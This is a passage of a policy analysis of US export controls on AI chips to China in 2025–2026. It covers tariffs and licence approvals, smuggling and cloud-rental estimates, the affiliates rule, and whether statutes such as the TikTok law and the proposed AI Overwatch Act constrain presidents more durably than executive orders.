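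This arrangement has a stronger legal basis than the 15 percent share. The rate is public, and the president acted under section 232 of the Trade Expansion Act of 1962, which lets him restrict imports that threaten national security. In 1976 the Supreme Court upheld licence fees on imported oil under the same section. Customs also collects the duty separately from BIS's review of a licence application, which makes it harder to challenge as a licence fee.

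But the oil fees were meant to reduce American dependence on imports, whereas the chip tariff exempts most chips that stay in the country and taxes those that pass through. The proclamation justifies this on the ground that imports threaten national security when they do not help build the American supply chain. A challenger could answer that the tariff is an export tax collected on arrival. The chips' route supports that argument, because they are shipped abroad from an American state. A court would have to decide whether the place of collection matters more than which goods are taxed. As with the earlier arrangement, the companies best placed to bring the case need the licences.

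### What the government would receive on $2.4 billion of sales

In the quarter ending 25 October 2026, Nvidia sold $2.4 billion of licensed chips to China from its Hopper family, which includes the H200, according to AsiaOne's *Nvidia stops shipping US-approved AI chips to China* (2026). The table applies each arrangement to sales of that size.

| Arrangement | Calculation | Government receives |
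|---|---|---|
| Ordinary export licence | No charge | $0 |
| 15 percent of revenue | $2.4 billion × 0.15 | $360 million |
| 25 percent tariff, if the customs value equals the sale price | $2.4 billion × 0.25 | $600 million |
| 25 percent tariff, if the customs value is half the sale price | $1.2 billion × 0.25 | $300 million |

The last two rows differ because a tariff is a percentage of the goods' value at the border, which may be lower than the price the Chinese customer pays, for example if customs used the price Nvidia paid its manufacturer. The tariff raises more than the old 15 percent share only if the customs value is above 60 percent of the customer's price (0.15 ÷ 0.25 = 0.6). The government would therefore normally receive no more from the tariff on a sale than the 25 percent Trump promised.

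### Many approvals, few deliveries

On 19 November 2026 the House Foreign Affairs Committee released licensing records that the government normally keeps confidential. Commerce had approved exports of 879,000 Nvidia and AMD chips to China between December 2025 and May 2026, according to *US signed off on sales of nearly 900,000 AI chips to China* (2026), a Reuters report in AsiaOne. That was about a quarter of the more than 3.4 million chips that companies had asked to ship.

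The approvals included 150,000 chips for Tencent, 75,000 for Alibaba, 43,000 for Baidu and 4,000 for the carmaker BYD. All four are on the Pentagon's list of companies it links to the Chinese military, and together they accounted for 31 percent of the approved chips. Chris McGuire, a former US official, said the figure cast doubt on whether Commerce had conducted any serious security review. The list does not by itself bar American exports to a company, so the approvals may have complied with the January rule. But they suggest that Commerce read the rule's ban on military users narrowly.

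Commerce replied that the rule had added significant security requirements for applicants. The Information's *U.S. Commerce Department Rushed to Clear Nvidia H200 Exports to China* reported, citing three people with knowledge of the matter, that BIS head Jeffrey Kessler had pressed staff to approve H200 sales faster.

The records mark the entries "Approved, not shipped", although McGuire spoke of chips "sent to China", according to EconoTimes' *U.S. Records Show Approvals for More Than 879,000 AI Chips for China* (2026). Far fewer chips were delivered than approved, mainly because of the Chinese government. Nvidia received its first H200 licence in February 2026 and told investors soon after that it did not know whether China would let the chips in. In July, Kessler told Congress that exports had been "minimal" (AsiaOne's *US official says Nvidia has begun shipping powerful H200 AI chips*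 (2026)).

China began to admit some H200s in August under its own case-by-case import licences. *H200 AI GPUs finally reach China under case-by-case import licenses* (James, 2026) reported that each buyer's American licence was thought to cover up to 100,000 chips, but most had to stay outside the mainland. By November, several large internet companies had received about 10,000 chips each, and around 600,000 more were in storage in Hong Kong, waiting for Beijing's permission. Most of the stored chips cannot have been part of Nvidia's $2.4 billion in sales, because dividing that sum among all 600,000 would put the price at only $4,000 each.

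On 17 November Kress, by then Nvidia's interim chief executive, said the company had stopped shipping licensed Hopper chips to China. She gave no reason and did not say whether the halt was permanent. Betz (2026) reported in *Nvidia halts China AI chip shipments despite US approval* that Nvidia had also left Chinese data-centre sales out of its next quarterly forecast. Huang had resigned the week before, and the circumstances of his departure had led to calls in Washington for a harder line on China.

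Commerce still cited the January rule as the basis of its H200 policy that week. Sales were legally possible, but they depended on Commerce, the Chinese government and Nvidia all wanting them at the same time, and for most of 2026 at least one of the three did not. A payment to the American government could secure only Commerce's support.

### The affiliates rule: 41 days in force, 14 months suspended

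The administration traded the affiliates rule for concessions from China, not for money. BIS keeps lists of foreign companies that American exporters may supply only with a licence, most importantly the Entity List. Until the rule took effect in September 2025, a listing did not automatically cover a company's legally separate subsidiaries. A listed company could therefore create a new subsidiary and buy through it until BIS noticed and listed that one too.

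The affiliates rule, an interim final rule that BIS published on 30 September 2025, was meant to end this practice. It extended the restrictions to any company at least 50 percent owned, directly or through other companies, by one or more listed companies. For example, if one listed company owned 30 percent of a chip buyer and another owned 20 percent, exporters needed a licence to sell to that buyer. The rule covered thousands of unlisted companies, so exporters had to investigate who owned their customers.

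China announced broad new controls on rare earths nine days later. These metals are essential for magnets in cars, electronics and weapons, and China refines most of the world's supply. Trump and Xi agreed a truce at the end of October, under which the United States would suspend the affiliates rule for a year from 10 November and China would suspend its new rare-earth controls for the same period.

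The American suspension was due to end on 9 November 2026. Four days earlier, the Bureau of Industry and Security (BIS) filed a notice, *Extension of the Suspension of Expansion of End-User Controls for Affiliates* (2026), that extended it to 10 January 2027. In the notice, BIS gave no reason for the extension and did not claim that the risk from unlisted subsidiaries had fallen. It had not yet considered the public comments on the original rule and said it would do so in future rulemaking.

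The Chinese government was more open about the connection with trade. On 9 November it extended its suspension of the export controls it had imposed on 16 American organisations in April 2025, also for two months, and attributed the decision to the eighth round of trade talks with the United States (Xinhua's *China extends suspension of export controls on 16 U.S. entities* (2026)). DIGITIMES's *US-China trade truce gains breathing room* (2026) likewise treated the American extension as part of the truce.

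By 10 January 2027 the affiliates rule will have been in force for 41 days and suspended for 14 months. Unlike the AI Diffusion Rule, which Commerce stopped enforcing without an end date, it returns automatically unless BIS acts again. The United States can therefore threaten in negotiations to let the suspension expire. A sale to a Chinese subsidiary could be legal when the exporter signs the contract but require a licence by the time of delivery.

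### Controls as leverage

The administration's case for trading away export controls is that the United States depends on Chinese rare earths and needs something to offer when China cuts them off. Export controls are among the few American measures that the Chinese government badly wants removed, and officials can restore them if China breaks its side of the agreement. David Sacks, then Trump's AI adviser, used this argument against a House bill to limit chip sales. He endorsed a post saying that the bill would handicap Trump's ability to position the United States against China, ArcaMax reported.

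Officials also argued that the H200 sales were good policy in their own right. Trump said they would support American jobs and benefit taxpayers, according to the law firm ArentFox Schiff's guide *BIS Relaxes Export License Review for H200 Chips to China and Macau*. Kessler said in a Bureau of Industry and Security press release that controlled sales would "strengthen the American technology ecosystem". The idea is that Chinese developers who build on Nvidia's chips and software will not help create a Chinese alternative.

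At a House hearing in January 2026, lawmakers and expert witnesses warned about giving China wider access to advanced chips, although they did not think China was about to overtake the United States in AI (Nextgov, *Lawmakers worry over new rule that will allow sales of Nvidia's H200*, 2026).

A broader objection is that export controls deter less once officials are known to trade them away. Controls deny goods to a buyer now, but they also work as a threat, because a company that helps the Chinese military or buys through a front risks losing American technology for years. That threat is weaker if the company expects its government to bargain the penalty away in the next round of talks. China answered the affiliates rule with controls of its own and obtained a suspension of the rule within weeks, which gave it good reason to retaliate against the next one. The United States also asks allies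 such as Japan and the Netherlands to restrict their own companies' sales of chip-making equipment. They have less reason to accept the lost sales if Washington may later give up its own controls in exchange for a tariff or a trade concession.

The evidence supports part of each case. The truce brought relief from the new rare-earth controls, so leverage had some value, but by November 2026 the two governments were renewing parts of the truce for only two months at a time. The evidence is weaker for the argument about dependence on American technology. Beijing restricted H200 imports to reduce that dependence, even though Chinese companies needed more computing power. Because those restrictions also kept most of the approved chips out of mainland China, the sales have so far strengthened Chinese AI less than critics feared.

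The loss of deterrence is harder to measure, because nobody can observe how many companies would have avoided military work or smuggling under a firmer policy. The truce also did not stop the United States from adding controls. BIS's new limits on remote access to chips took effect ten days after it extended the suspension of the affiliates rule.

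## What a reversal leaves in place

The Commerce Department can quickly drop an export control and bring it back, but it can't always reverse the effects. Reinstating a control does not recover chips that have already reached data centres in China. A blocked sale can go ahead once the control is lifted, but only if the customer still wants the chip and the customer's government allows the purchase. The United States can therefore lose part of its lead in computing power by wrongly loosening a control, and American companies can lose a market if it wrongly tightens one.

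Neither loss is completely permanent. A chip delivered in 2025 will be far behind the best ones within a few years, although any model trained on it will remain. Many of the American chips that Chinese companies use are in other countries, such as Malaysia and Japan, where the operator can cut off access.

### Chips already in China

Chinese companies had legally imported almost $18 billion worth of H20s by the time Commerce restricted the chip in April 2025, according to Epoch AI's *Diversion and resale* (2026). Together, these chips had the raw speed of about 220,000 H100s. An H20 has about 15 percent of an H100's total processing performance (TPP), so this was roughly 1.5 million chips, and the restriction did not affect any of them.

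Epoch AI also used two methods to estimate how many chips smugglers had brought into China by the end of 2025. For the first, it listed the cases that prosecutors and journalists had alleged, discounted the doubtful ones, and scaled up the total to account for undetected smuggling. Its central estimate assumed that a quarter of the smuggling had been detected, within a possible range of 10 to 80 percent. For the second, it multiplied the number of black-market sellers in China by the number of chips each probably sold in a year. The central results were 530,000 and 700,000 H100 equivalents, respectively.

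The two results are close, but both depend heavily on guesses about hidden trade. Two of the documented cases, involving employees of the server maker Supermicro and the Singaporean cloud company Megaspeed, account for about 250,000 of the 282,000 H100 equivalents on Epoch AI's list. Most of the allegations remain unproven in court, and some of the missing chips may never have reached China.

An earlier study by the Center for a New American Security, a think tank, drew partly on 132 listings for controlled chips on three Chinese online marketplaces (CNAS, 2025). The stock that sellers claimed to hold implied about 100,000 H100s in December 2024, though the researchers called these data patchy and probably unreliable.

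The research company SemiAnalysis instead measured the chips by their electric power. On 12 November 2026, Patel, Doug and colleagues (2026) wrote in *Nvidia and the World Without Jensen* that more than 1.5 gigawatts of restricted Nvidia chips had ended up in China, not counting chips that Nvidia had designed to fit the rules. If each chip needs 1.5 to 2 kilowatts, including its share of the server and cooling, that is between 750,000 and a million chips. The figure comes from a model of chip production and shipments that SemiAnalysis sells to subscribers, so outsiders cannot easily check it.

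Three weeks later, SemiAnalysis set out some public evidence in *No Red Flags* (Nanos, Patel and Sherman, 2026). China records 75 times more server imports from Taiwan, by value, than Taiwan records as exports to China. China counts goods by where they were made and Taiwan by where they go next, so a Taiwanese server that travels through Malaysia appears only in the Chinese figure. The same customs category includes ordinary servers, which are legal to export. But the servers arriving through Malaysia and Indonesia cost $350,000 to $450,000 each on average, and SemiAnalysis argues that only AI servers cost that much.

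This is good evidence that valuable AI servers reached China through other countries, especially in 2026, when the average price jumped. It does not establish the 1.5-gigawatt total, and an average price cannot show which chips a server contained. A narrower comparison in Epoch AI's *Geopolitics of AI* supports the same conclusion, since China recorded $3.8 billion of server imports from Malaysia in 2024 and 2025, while Malaysia recorded only $0.6 billion of exports to China. The research group C4ADS (2026) also used Chinese government records to trace restricted Nvidia chips to universities and research institutes.

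Chip smuggling predates the reversals of 2025 and remained illegal throughout them. Epoch AI estimates that it tripled between 2024 and 2025, from 159,000 to 480,000 H100 equivalents, but tighter export controls explain part of the increase. The *Financial Times* found that smugglers moved more than $1 billion of chips into China in the roughly three months after Commerce restricted the H20.

Critics of loosening have a better argument about the AI Diffusion Rule. Its worldwide licence requirement would have covered large sales to companies in Malaysia and Singapore, and Commerce might have stopped some of the diversion there. But the rule would have come too late for much of the best-documented case. Companies did not have to comply until 15 May 2025, and prosecutors say at least $510 million of Supermicro servers reached China in April and May of that year.

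### Chips that Chinese companies rent abroad

Renting was legal, and therefore less secret than smuggling, but its scale is even harder to estimate. King (2026) calculated a lower and an upper limit in *How much US compute is China renting from the cloud?* The lower limit is the sum of the deals that journalists had reported. The upper limit starts from the roughly 20 million H100 equivalents that chip companies had sold worldwide since 2022. Subtracting sales to China and to companies that do not rent out chips left 16 million, subtracting the chips that American AI laboratories use left 11 million, and further adjustments left 9 million. That is the entire commercial rental market, and King thinks the true Chinese share is probably near the lower limit.

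| What the estimate covers | H100 equivalents | Source |
|---|---|---|
| H20s that China imported before April 2025 | 220,000 | Epoch AI |
| Chips smuggled into China by the end of 2025 | 660,000 (90 percent range: 290,000 to 1.6 million) | Epoch AI |
| Chips rented abroad, from reported deals | 670,000 | King |
| All chips available to rent worldwide | 9 million | King |

Analysts at the newsletter ChinaTalk put the rented total at about 1 million. Epoch AI's figures imply that China had acquired another 1.2 million H100 equivalents legally or from its own factories. By these estimates, smuggled and rented chips would provide slightly more than half of the computing power available to Chinese companies. *What's going on with Jensen Huang, Megaspeed, and export controls?* (Grunewald, 2026) puts the share at almost half.

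The rentals had become large. ByteDance, TikTok's owner, planned to use 36,000 Nvidia B200 chips in Malaysia, according to The Online Citizen's *ByteDance deploying 36,000 Nvidia B200 chips in Malaysia* (2026). Tencent agreed to pay a Japanese cloud company $1.2 billion for access to 15,000 B200s. The Carnegie Endowment (2026) found that Chinese customers have reserved much of the new capacity in Southeast Asia for five to seven years.

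This business, too, began before Trump took office. SemiAnalysis' *2025 AI Diffusion Export Controls*, written while the Diffusion Rule was pending, described ByteDance as already having "unfettered access" to chips abroad and counted about three gigawatts of data-centre capacity under construction in Malaysia. TechSpot, citing *Financial Times* interviews with people with direct knowledge, reported that Chinese companies moved more of their training to Southeast Asia after April 2025. The H20 restriction seems to have pushed some demand into this business as well as into smuggling.

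But not enforcing the Diffusion Rule probably let the business grow larger. A B200 has a TPP of about 36,000, so ByteDance's planned cluster comes to 1.3 billion TPP. Malaysia's entire quota for 2025 to 2027 would have been 790 million. Under the rule, a cluster of that size would have needed either an owner with special approval, such as a large American cloud provider, or an agreement between Malaysia and the United States to double the quota.

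### Why Chinese buyers did not come back

On 31 July 2025, seventeen days after Nvidia announced that H20 sales would resume, China's internet regulator summoned the company to explain alleged security weaknesses in the chip. Nvidia denied that it had built any means of remote control into the chip. In September the regulator told large Chinese technology companies to stop buying Nvidia's AI chips. Nvidia's H20 sales under the new licences were a tiny fraction of its sales before the April restriction.

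The H200 met similar resistance. China began to admit the chips only in August 2026, eight months after Trump approved their sale. American conditions may have caused some of the delay. According to The Online Citizen, US officials were willing in March to let ByteDance buy the chip, but Nvidia had not accepted their proposed terms.

Chinese companies still wanted Nvidia's chips. Exporters would hardly have applied to ship millions of them to China without likely buyers. In November, when a scandal over Jensen Huang's relationship with a former Megaspeed executive made new restrictions likely, Chinese AI companies hurried to rent Nvidia chips abroad, according to AsiaOne's *Chinese AI firms rush to secure Nvidia chip capacity* (2026). Many of Nvidia's Chinese customers would probably have returned if their government had not stopped them.

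The American reversals gave Beijing a stronger case for replacing foreign chips. A Chinese company that had planned around Nvidia's H20 suddenly lost its supply in April 2025, and when sales resumed, American officials described the chip as something they had traded in negotiations. A buyer could reasonably expect them to withdraw it again. But China had already been trying to replace foreign chips for a decade, and Huawei, its leading AI chip designer, had been under American restrictions since 2019.

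The growth of Chinese suppliers also began too early for the 2025 reversals to explain all of it. Cambricon, another Chinese designer of AI chips, reported more than forty times as much revenue in the first quarter of 2025 as a year earlier, and that quarter ended before Commerce restricted the H20. SemiAnalysis' *Huawei Ascend Production Ramp* estimated that SMIC, China's largest chip manufacturer, would be able to make 45,000 advanced wafers a month by the end of 2025, and forecast 60,000 in 2026 and 80,000 in 2027. Chip factories take years to plan and equip, so SMIC must have begun much of that expansion before April 2025. Huawei was also still using a stock of chip components made by TSMC in Taiwan.

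The reversals changed demand more than supply. With the H20 gone, Huawei and Cambricon no longer had to compete with a chip that Chinese companies had bought in huge numbers and whose software their engineers already knew. Huawei and Cambricon can use revenue from those companies to improve their own chips and software, which would make Nvidia's return harder even if Beijing allowed it. For now, a shortage of the fast memory that AI chips need limits how many chips Chinese manufacturers can make, so Beijing's import limits still leave Chinese developers short of computing power.

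### Ninety days for existing data centres

The chip rule of November 2026 is meant to restore some control over the chips that Chinese companies rent abroad. A data centre that already provided them with more than 12 million TPP has until 17 February 2027, 90 days after the rule took effect, to obtain a licence. ByteDance's planned Malaysian cluster would be about 100 times over that limit. Operators that continue without a licence will "face future export restrictions", according to the text Morrison Foerster quotes.

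The threat concerns future supplies, probably because the control applies when someone exports, re-exports or transfers a chip, or changes its use. An operator that installed its chips for a Chinese customer before 19 November may have done none of these things since. BIS can deny that operator the next generation of chips, which is a serious penalty for a company that has to keep upgrading. But the rule doesn't let BIS remove the chips already installed, and BIS cannot undo any training the customer has finished.

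BIS made a separate allowance for chips that were already in transit when the rule took effect, which excludes orders still in a warehouse. Shipments that meet the rule's conditions can finish their journey within 30 days without a new licence. AIAIAI.FYI's *SemiAnalysis* (2026) gives the deadline as Monday 21 December because the thirtieth day falls on a Saturday.

Companies reacted before either deadline. Nanos and colleagues cite a report in the Korean outlet Chosun Biz that Nvidia told the companies that build its AI servers to stop sending them to Indonesia, Malaysia, Singapore and Thailand. They add that banks have reportedly paused loans for related projects and that some operators with Chinese tenants are trying to sell their Nvidia chips. SemiAnalysis also counts $12.58 billion of cloud business that customers have delayed or cancelled, according to AIAIAI.FYI. Nvidia had already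 begun to limit overseas cloud rentals for Chinese customers. A week before BIS released the rule, *Nvidia cracks down on overseas cloud AI GPU rentals for China* (Downing, 2026) reported that Nvidia's cloud partners faced a 51 percent quota for non-Chinese customers.

The most contentious part of the rule is BIS's statements about the legal status of data centres that had served Chinese companies before November. Morrison Foerster call these statements significant but contestable. Operators have a strong reply, because older BIS opinions treated remote computing as outside export rules. The law firm Wiley's *BIS Issues Interim Final Rule on Remote Access to Supercomputing Capabilities* (2026) therefore concludes that the earlier controls did not bar such services. BIS had also told genuine data-centre operators in May 2026 that they could keep using their installed chips until further notice,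 according to Sandler, Travis & Rosenberg's *BIS Clarifies Export Licensing Requirement for Advanced Computing Items* (2026).

BIS has a stronger case against particular operators than against chip rental as a whole. Companies that rented out chips were never allowed to make false statements about who was buying them, and separate rules already restricted military uses. But if BIS now treats ordinary rentals from before November as violations, companies will have less reason to trust its guidance the next time it relaxes a control.

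### Staff, expertise and information

Government expertise is also easier to lose than to rebuild. Executive Order 14110 directed agencies to recruit AI specialists, and by July 2024 the Biden White House had counted more than 200 hires. Revoking the order did not dismiss any of them, but later decisions did more damage. In March 2025 the government closed 18F, a team of software specialists that helped other agencies. It also dismissed many recent recruits across the civil service, where employees have little job protection in their first year or two.

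Those dismissals threatened the AI Safety Institute in particular. Its first director, Elizabeth Kelly, left in February 2025. The same month, news organisations reported that NIST, the institute's parent agency, was preparing to dismiss about 500 recent hires. Much of the institute's staff fell into that group because the institute was so new. It is unclear how many evaluators it lost, but it kept enough expertise to publish a detailed evaluation of DeepSeek's models that September under its new name, CAISI.

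When OMB replaced Biden's memoranda on government use of AI in April 2025, it also kept the requirement for each agency to have a chief AI officer. These officials oversee how their own agencies use AI, but they do not test what developers build.

The information BIS had collected from developers lost its usefulness sooner than the staff did. Revoking the order did not require BIS to destroy the survey answers, but they described training plans and security measures from 2024. Without new reports, officials could soon learn little from them about the models companies were building. A new survey could update the information within months if BIS still had people who knew what to ask.

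A testing team takes longer to replace than a reporting system. When the Commerce Department restricted Anthropic's models in June 2026, it could call on CAISI's researchers to examine Fable 5's safeguards. If CAISI had closed along with the reporting system, the department would have had to compete for specialists with the companies whose models it wanted to test.

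## Whether statutes last longer

President Trump ended the reporting duties Biden had imposed on AI developers by signing an order, and his Commerce Department stopped applying the AI Diffusion Rule by posting a press release. Only a new law can repeal a statute. Both chambers of Congress must pass it, and most bills need 60 of the 100 votes in the Senate, so 41 senators can usually block a repeal. The president must then sign the repeal, or two-thirds of each chamber must override a veto.

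An older export control, set by statute, lasted more than fifteen years under three presidents. In 1998, after reports that American companies had helped China improve its rockets, Congress used the annual defence bill to move commercial satellites from the Commerce Department's export list to the State Department's stricter munitions list. *Congress Enters the Chip Wars* (Khawam, 2026) cites this as a case of Congress reversing a president's loosening of high-technology exports. Manufacturers complained for years that European competitors were winning orders by building satellites without American parts. But no president could move satellites back until Congress returned that power in January 2013, and most of them stayed on the munitions list until November 2014.

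The satellite law worked because it took a decision away from the president. Many statutes do not do that, and even those that do can go unenforced, expire or, if a state passed them, be challenged by the federal government.

### Powers that a president can leave unused

Congress did not repeal any of the laws behind the controls that ended in 2025. The Defense Production Act and the Export Control Reform Act stayed in force, but they mainly grant powers that a president can choose not to use.

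Even ECRA's firmer provisions leave the main decision to officials. Under section 4817, Commerce must at least require a licence to send an emerging technology to a country under a US arms embargo. But Commerce first has to identify the technology as emerging, and it can then grant every licence exporters request.

Congress had practical reasons for writing the law this way. It has passed four comprehensive statutes on exports of dual-use goods since 1949, according to Khawam, and has left the detailed, urgent decisions to the executive branch because officials can make them faster. But this makes it hard for Congress to override the president's choices. If it dislikes how a president uses a delegated power, it has to pass a new statute, probably over a veto that 34 senators can sustain.

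### The TikTok law: upheld by the Supreme Court, suspended by the president

In April 2024 Congress passed a law that left much less to the president. It gave ByteDance until 19 January 2025 to sell TikTok's American business. If ByteDance missed the deadline, American app stores and hosting companies could no longer distribute or support the app, and those that did faced fines of up to $5,000 for each user who gained access through them. TikTok had about 170 million American users, so the fines could in theory have reached $850 billion. The president could extend the deadline once, by up to 90 days, if he certified to Congress that a sale was well advanced and that binding agreements were in place.

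The Supreme Court upheld the law unanimously on 17 January 2025. TikTok went offline for American users the next evening, and Apple and Google removed it from their app stores. On 20 January, Trump ordered the Justice Department not to enforce the law for 75 days. He did not make the certification that the law required for an extension. Four more orders followed:

| Date of order | Enforcement suspended until |
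|---|---|
| 20 January 2025 | 5 April 2025 |
| 4 April 2025 | 19 June 2025 |
| 19 June 2025 | 17 September 2025 |
| 16 September 2025 | 16 December 2025 |
| 25 September 2025 | 23 January 2026 |

Apple and Google did not rely on the first order alone. A president can resume enforcement at any time, and the government generally has five years to seek a civil penalty, so a later administration could have fined them for everything they did during the suspension. They restored TikTok on 13 February, after Attorney General Pam Bondi wrote to them. Bondi told these and other companies in letters that they had not violated the law and that the Justice Department was permanently giving up any claims against them. She argued that an abrupt shutdown would interfere with the president's constitutional duties in national security and foreign affairs.

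This went further than ordinary enforcement discretion. Prosecutors can choose which cases to bring, but the Constitution requires the president to "take Care that the Laws be faithfully executed", and Bondi in effect told companies that they could lawfully do what Congress had forbidden. A later attorney general could argue that she had no power to give that assurance, but the companies would have a good defence, because courts are reluctant to punish someone for following an official assurance.

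No court stopped the orders, mainly because the law gave only the attorney general the power to seek penalties. In *Heckler v. Chaney* (1985), the Supreme Court held that judges should normally presume they cannot review an agency's decision not to enforce a law. In *United States v. Texas* (2023), it ruled that two states could not sue to make the federal government arrest more immigrants. A rival social network might have sued, claiming that TikTok was taking its advertisers, but it would have had to overcome both decisions and antagonise the administration. Congress could have given competitors or states a right to sue, but they would still have had to show an injury.

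The statute still had more effect than a revoked executive order, because it led to a version of the sale Congress wanted. ByteDance could not be sure that Trump would keep suspending the law, and in January 2026, a year after the deadline, it transferred the American business to a joint venture with American and other investors. It kept 19.9 percent, just below the 20 percent at which the law treats an app as foreign-controlled. Critics questioned whether the deal met the law's separate ban on cooperation over the recommendation algorithm, because ByteDance licensed its algorithm to the new company. But the law lets the president decide whether a sale qualifies, and Trump had already approved this one in his September order.

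### Expiry dates

Most of the DPA's powers lapse unless Congress renews them, and in 2018 Congress set their expiry for 30 September 2025. Those powers included Section 705, the basis for the reporting duties Biden imposed.

Congress had not renewed the powers by that date. It later extended them only to 30 September 2026, although earlier renewals had usually lasted several years. Even if Trump had kept Executive Order 14110, its reporting duties would have kept their legal basis only if Congress renewed the powers twice in about a year.

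The powers had lapsed before. Congress let the DPA expire in October 1990, while the United States was sending troops to the Gulf, and did not restore it until the following August. In the meantime, President George H. W. Bush used other statutes to give military orders priority. Export controls survived a much longer lapse in their statute. ECRA's predecessor expired in August 2001, and successive presidents kept the export regulations in force under emergency powers until 2018 by renewing a declaration of national emergency every year.

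In both cases, presidents preserved controls they wanted. An expiry date threatens a control much more when the president would like to drop it, because he can let it lapse without having to defend a repeal. ECRA has no expiry date.

### California, New York and federal pre-emption

With no federal statute on frontier developers, states passed their own. California's governor, Gavin Newsom, signed SB 53 on 29 September 2025. It covers developers that train models with more than 10^26 operations, the same threshold as Biden's order. Its main duties apply to those with annual revenue above $500 million, which must publish and follow a plan for managing catastrophic risks. All covered developers must report critical safety incidents to the state, normally within 15 days. The attorney general can seek penalties of up to $1 million for each violation.

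New York's legislature passed the RAISE Act in June 2025, with fines of up to $10 million for a first violation and $30 million for later ones. Governor Kathy Hochul signed it in December only after legislators had agreed to cut the fines to $1 million and $3 million and to bring most of the duties into line with California's. New York kept a 72-hour deadline for reporting incidents, which is shorter than California's. The law was due to take effect on 1 January 2027.

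Trump had signed an order against state AI laws on 11 December 2025, about a week before Hochul acted. It created a Justice Department task force to sue states, directed the Commerce Department to list state laws it considered too burdensome, and threatened to withhold some federal broadband money from states with those laws. It also called for a draft federal law that would override most state rules on AI.

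An executive order cannot by itself cancel a state statute. The Justice Department could ask judges to strike down SB 53 by arguing that it burdens interstate trade, but the Supreme Court took a narrow view of that argument in 2023, when it upheld a California law on pork sold in the state. SB 53 took effect on 1 January 2026, three weeks after Trump signed the order.

Congress has more power to block state AI laws, because federal law overrides conflicting state law, but it had already refused twice to use that power. In July 2025 the Senate voted 99–1 to remove a ten-year moratorium on state AI laws from Trump's tax and spending bill. House Republican leaders then tried to put pre-emption into the defence bill for 2026, with Trump's support, but that attempt also failed.

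The 2026 proposals offered federal duties in exchange for limits on state laws. In June, Jay Obernolte, a California Republican, and Lori Trahan, a Massachusetts Democrat, released a draft bill that would stop states from making or enforcing laws "targeting the development of AI models" for three years, as Law360 reported in *Draft House Bill Aims To Set Federal AI Regulatory Standard*. That wording would probably cover both SB 53 and the RAISE Act. A Senate draft from September would also override state laws.

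The same rules that make a federal statute hard to repeal have so far protected these state laws from Congress. The states themselves made the larger changes. New York weakened its law before it took effect, and in August 2025 Colorado postponed its law on algorithmic discrimination by five months.

### The chip proposal that Congress dropped in 2025

Members of Congress have tried to turn chip controls into commands that a president cannot ignore. The GAIN AI Act, from Republican senator Jim Banks, would have put American chip buyers ahead of Chinese ones. Under the text in the Congressional Record (2025), an exporter would have had to certify three things about the chip it wanted to sell:

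- it had no backlog of orders from American customers for that chip or a comparable one;
- it could not foresee that the export would cause such a backlog or reduce production for American customers;
- it was not offering foreign buyers a better price or better terms than American ones.

The head of BIS "shall deny the application" if the certification is missing, though the president's officials could still approve or refuse a certified sale as they wished. The bill would have limited chip exports to China during a shortage, but not when Nvidia had enough chips for everyone.

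The Senate passed an AI export control bill in October 2025 as an amendment to the defence bill (Washington Technology, *AI export control bill passes Senate as NDAA amendment*, 2025). According to Khawam, congressional negotiators removed the amendment from the final defence bill after lobbying by Nvidia and the White House.

Banks's office later pointed out that Commerce had adopted the main principles of GAIN AI in its H200 rule of January 2026, which also protects American buyers. But Commerce can change that rule without Congress's approval, so the protection lasts only as long as the administration wants it.

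### How the AI Overwatch Act would limit a president

The most important successor to GAIN AI is the AI Overwatch Act. Brian Mast, the Republican chairman of the House Foreign Affairs Committee, introduced it, and his committee approved it 42 to 2 on 21 January 2026. In April, Banks introduced a Senate version with Elizabeth Warren and four other senators from both parties.

The Senate version of the *AI OVERWATCH Act* (2026) divides advanced data-centre chips into two classes. Chips with a TPP of 21,000 or more are all "restricted". Nvidia's B200, from the Blackwell generation that followed the H200, has a TPP of about 36,000. Under the bill, BIS "shall deny all licenses" for restricted chips if the buyer is in China or another country of concern, or has its headquarters or parent company there. The bill contains no national security waiver and no end date for the ban. By contrast, the law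 that forbids arms sales to state sponsors of terrorism lets the president waive the ban if he finds a sale essential to national security.

"Covered" chips are less powerful ones such as the H200. BIS could still license them, but it would have to send two congressional committees the application and proposed licence at least 30 days beforehand, or 60 days in summer. It would also have to certify that the buyer "has not, does not, and will not support or enable" Chinese military, intelligence, surveillance or cyber capabilities. An honest official would find it difficult to certify this for a company on the Pentagon's list of Chinese military companies, such as Tencent. But the official who signs the certificate works for the president, and the bill creates no independent check on whether it is true.

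#### A future H20 would escape the ban

To stop manufacturers from designing chips just below the limit, the bill also places many weaker chips in the restricted class if they first went on sale after 1 January 2026. Khawam concludes that companies could not design future chips around the rules. Nvidia's H20 shows that they probably could. A new chip would be restricted if it met any of these tests:

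| Test for a new chip | H20's figures | Met? |
|---|---|---|
| TPP of 4,800 or more | 2,368 | No |
| TPP of 2,400 or more, and density of 1.6 or more | 2,368 and 2.9 | No |
| TPP of 1,600 or more, and density of 3.2 or more | 2,368 and 2.9 | No |

If Nvidia launched a chip with the same figures in 2027, the ban would therefore not apply to it. The chip would still count as a covered chip, because that class includes any chip with memory bandwidth of at least 1,400 gigabytes a second, and the H20's is about 4,000. BIS could license it after notifying Congress. The bill closes the gap that the H20 used, but it does so by adding paperwork and leaves the final decision with the administration.

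The ban would, however, cover a cut-down Blackwell chip with a TPP of 4,800 or more. Nvidia has proposed one for China, the B30A, which the government was reviewing in July, according to Forkast.

#### Strategy first, sales later

The bill would cancel every existing licence to send covered chips to China, including most of those Commerce approved between December 2025 and May 2026, if the chips had not yet shipped. It would then freeze new licences until 14 days after Commerce sent Congress an "American Artificial Intelligence Victory Strategy", a plan for staying ahead of China.

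But the bill sets no deadline for the strategy, so an administration could write it quickly if it wanted to resume H200 sales, or take years if it opposed them. The strategy would also start a 24-month period in which nobody could change the bill's technical thresholds. After that, BIS could change them 30 days after consulting Congress, if the change did not harm national security and a committee of government departments approved it. The officials who vote for those departments serve under the president.

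#### Why a vote in Congress is a weak brake

In June 2026 Mast offered a version as an amendment to the House defence bill that would also let Congress stop a particular sale. The House Rules Committee's *Amendment to Rules Comm. Print 119–33* (2026) would bar BIS from issuing a licence if Congress "enacts a joint resolution" against it within 30 days of receiving the certification. The president would have ten days, not counting Sundays, to decide whether to veto the resolution, so both chambers would probably have to pass it in less than three weeks to leave time for an override.

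Congress took this idea from its review of major arms sales. Khawam found that members have introduced about 300 resolutions against such sales in fifty years, and that none has blocked a sale. In 2019 both chambers passed resolutions against sales to Saudi Arabia and the United Arab Emirates, but Trump vetoed them and the Senate failed to override the vetoes.

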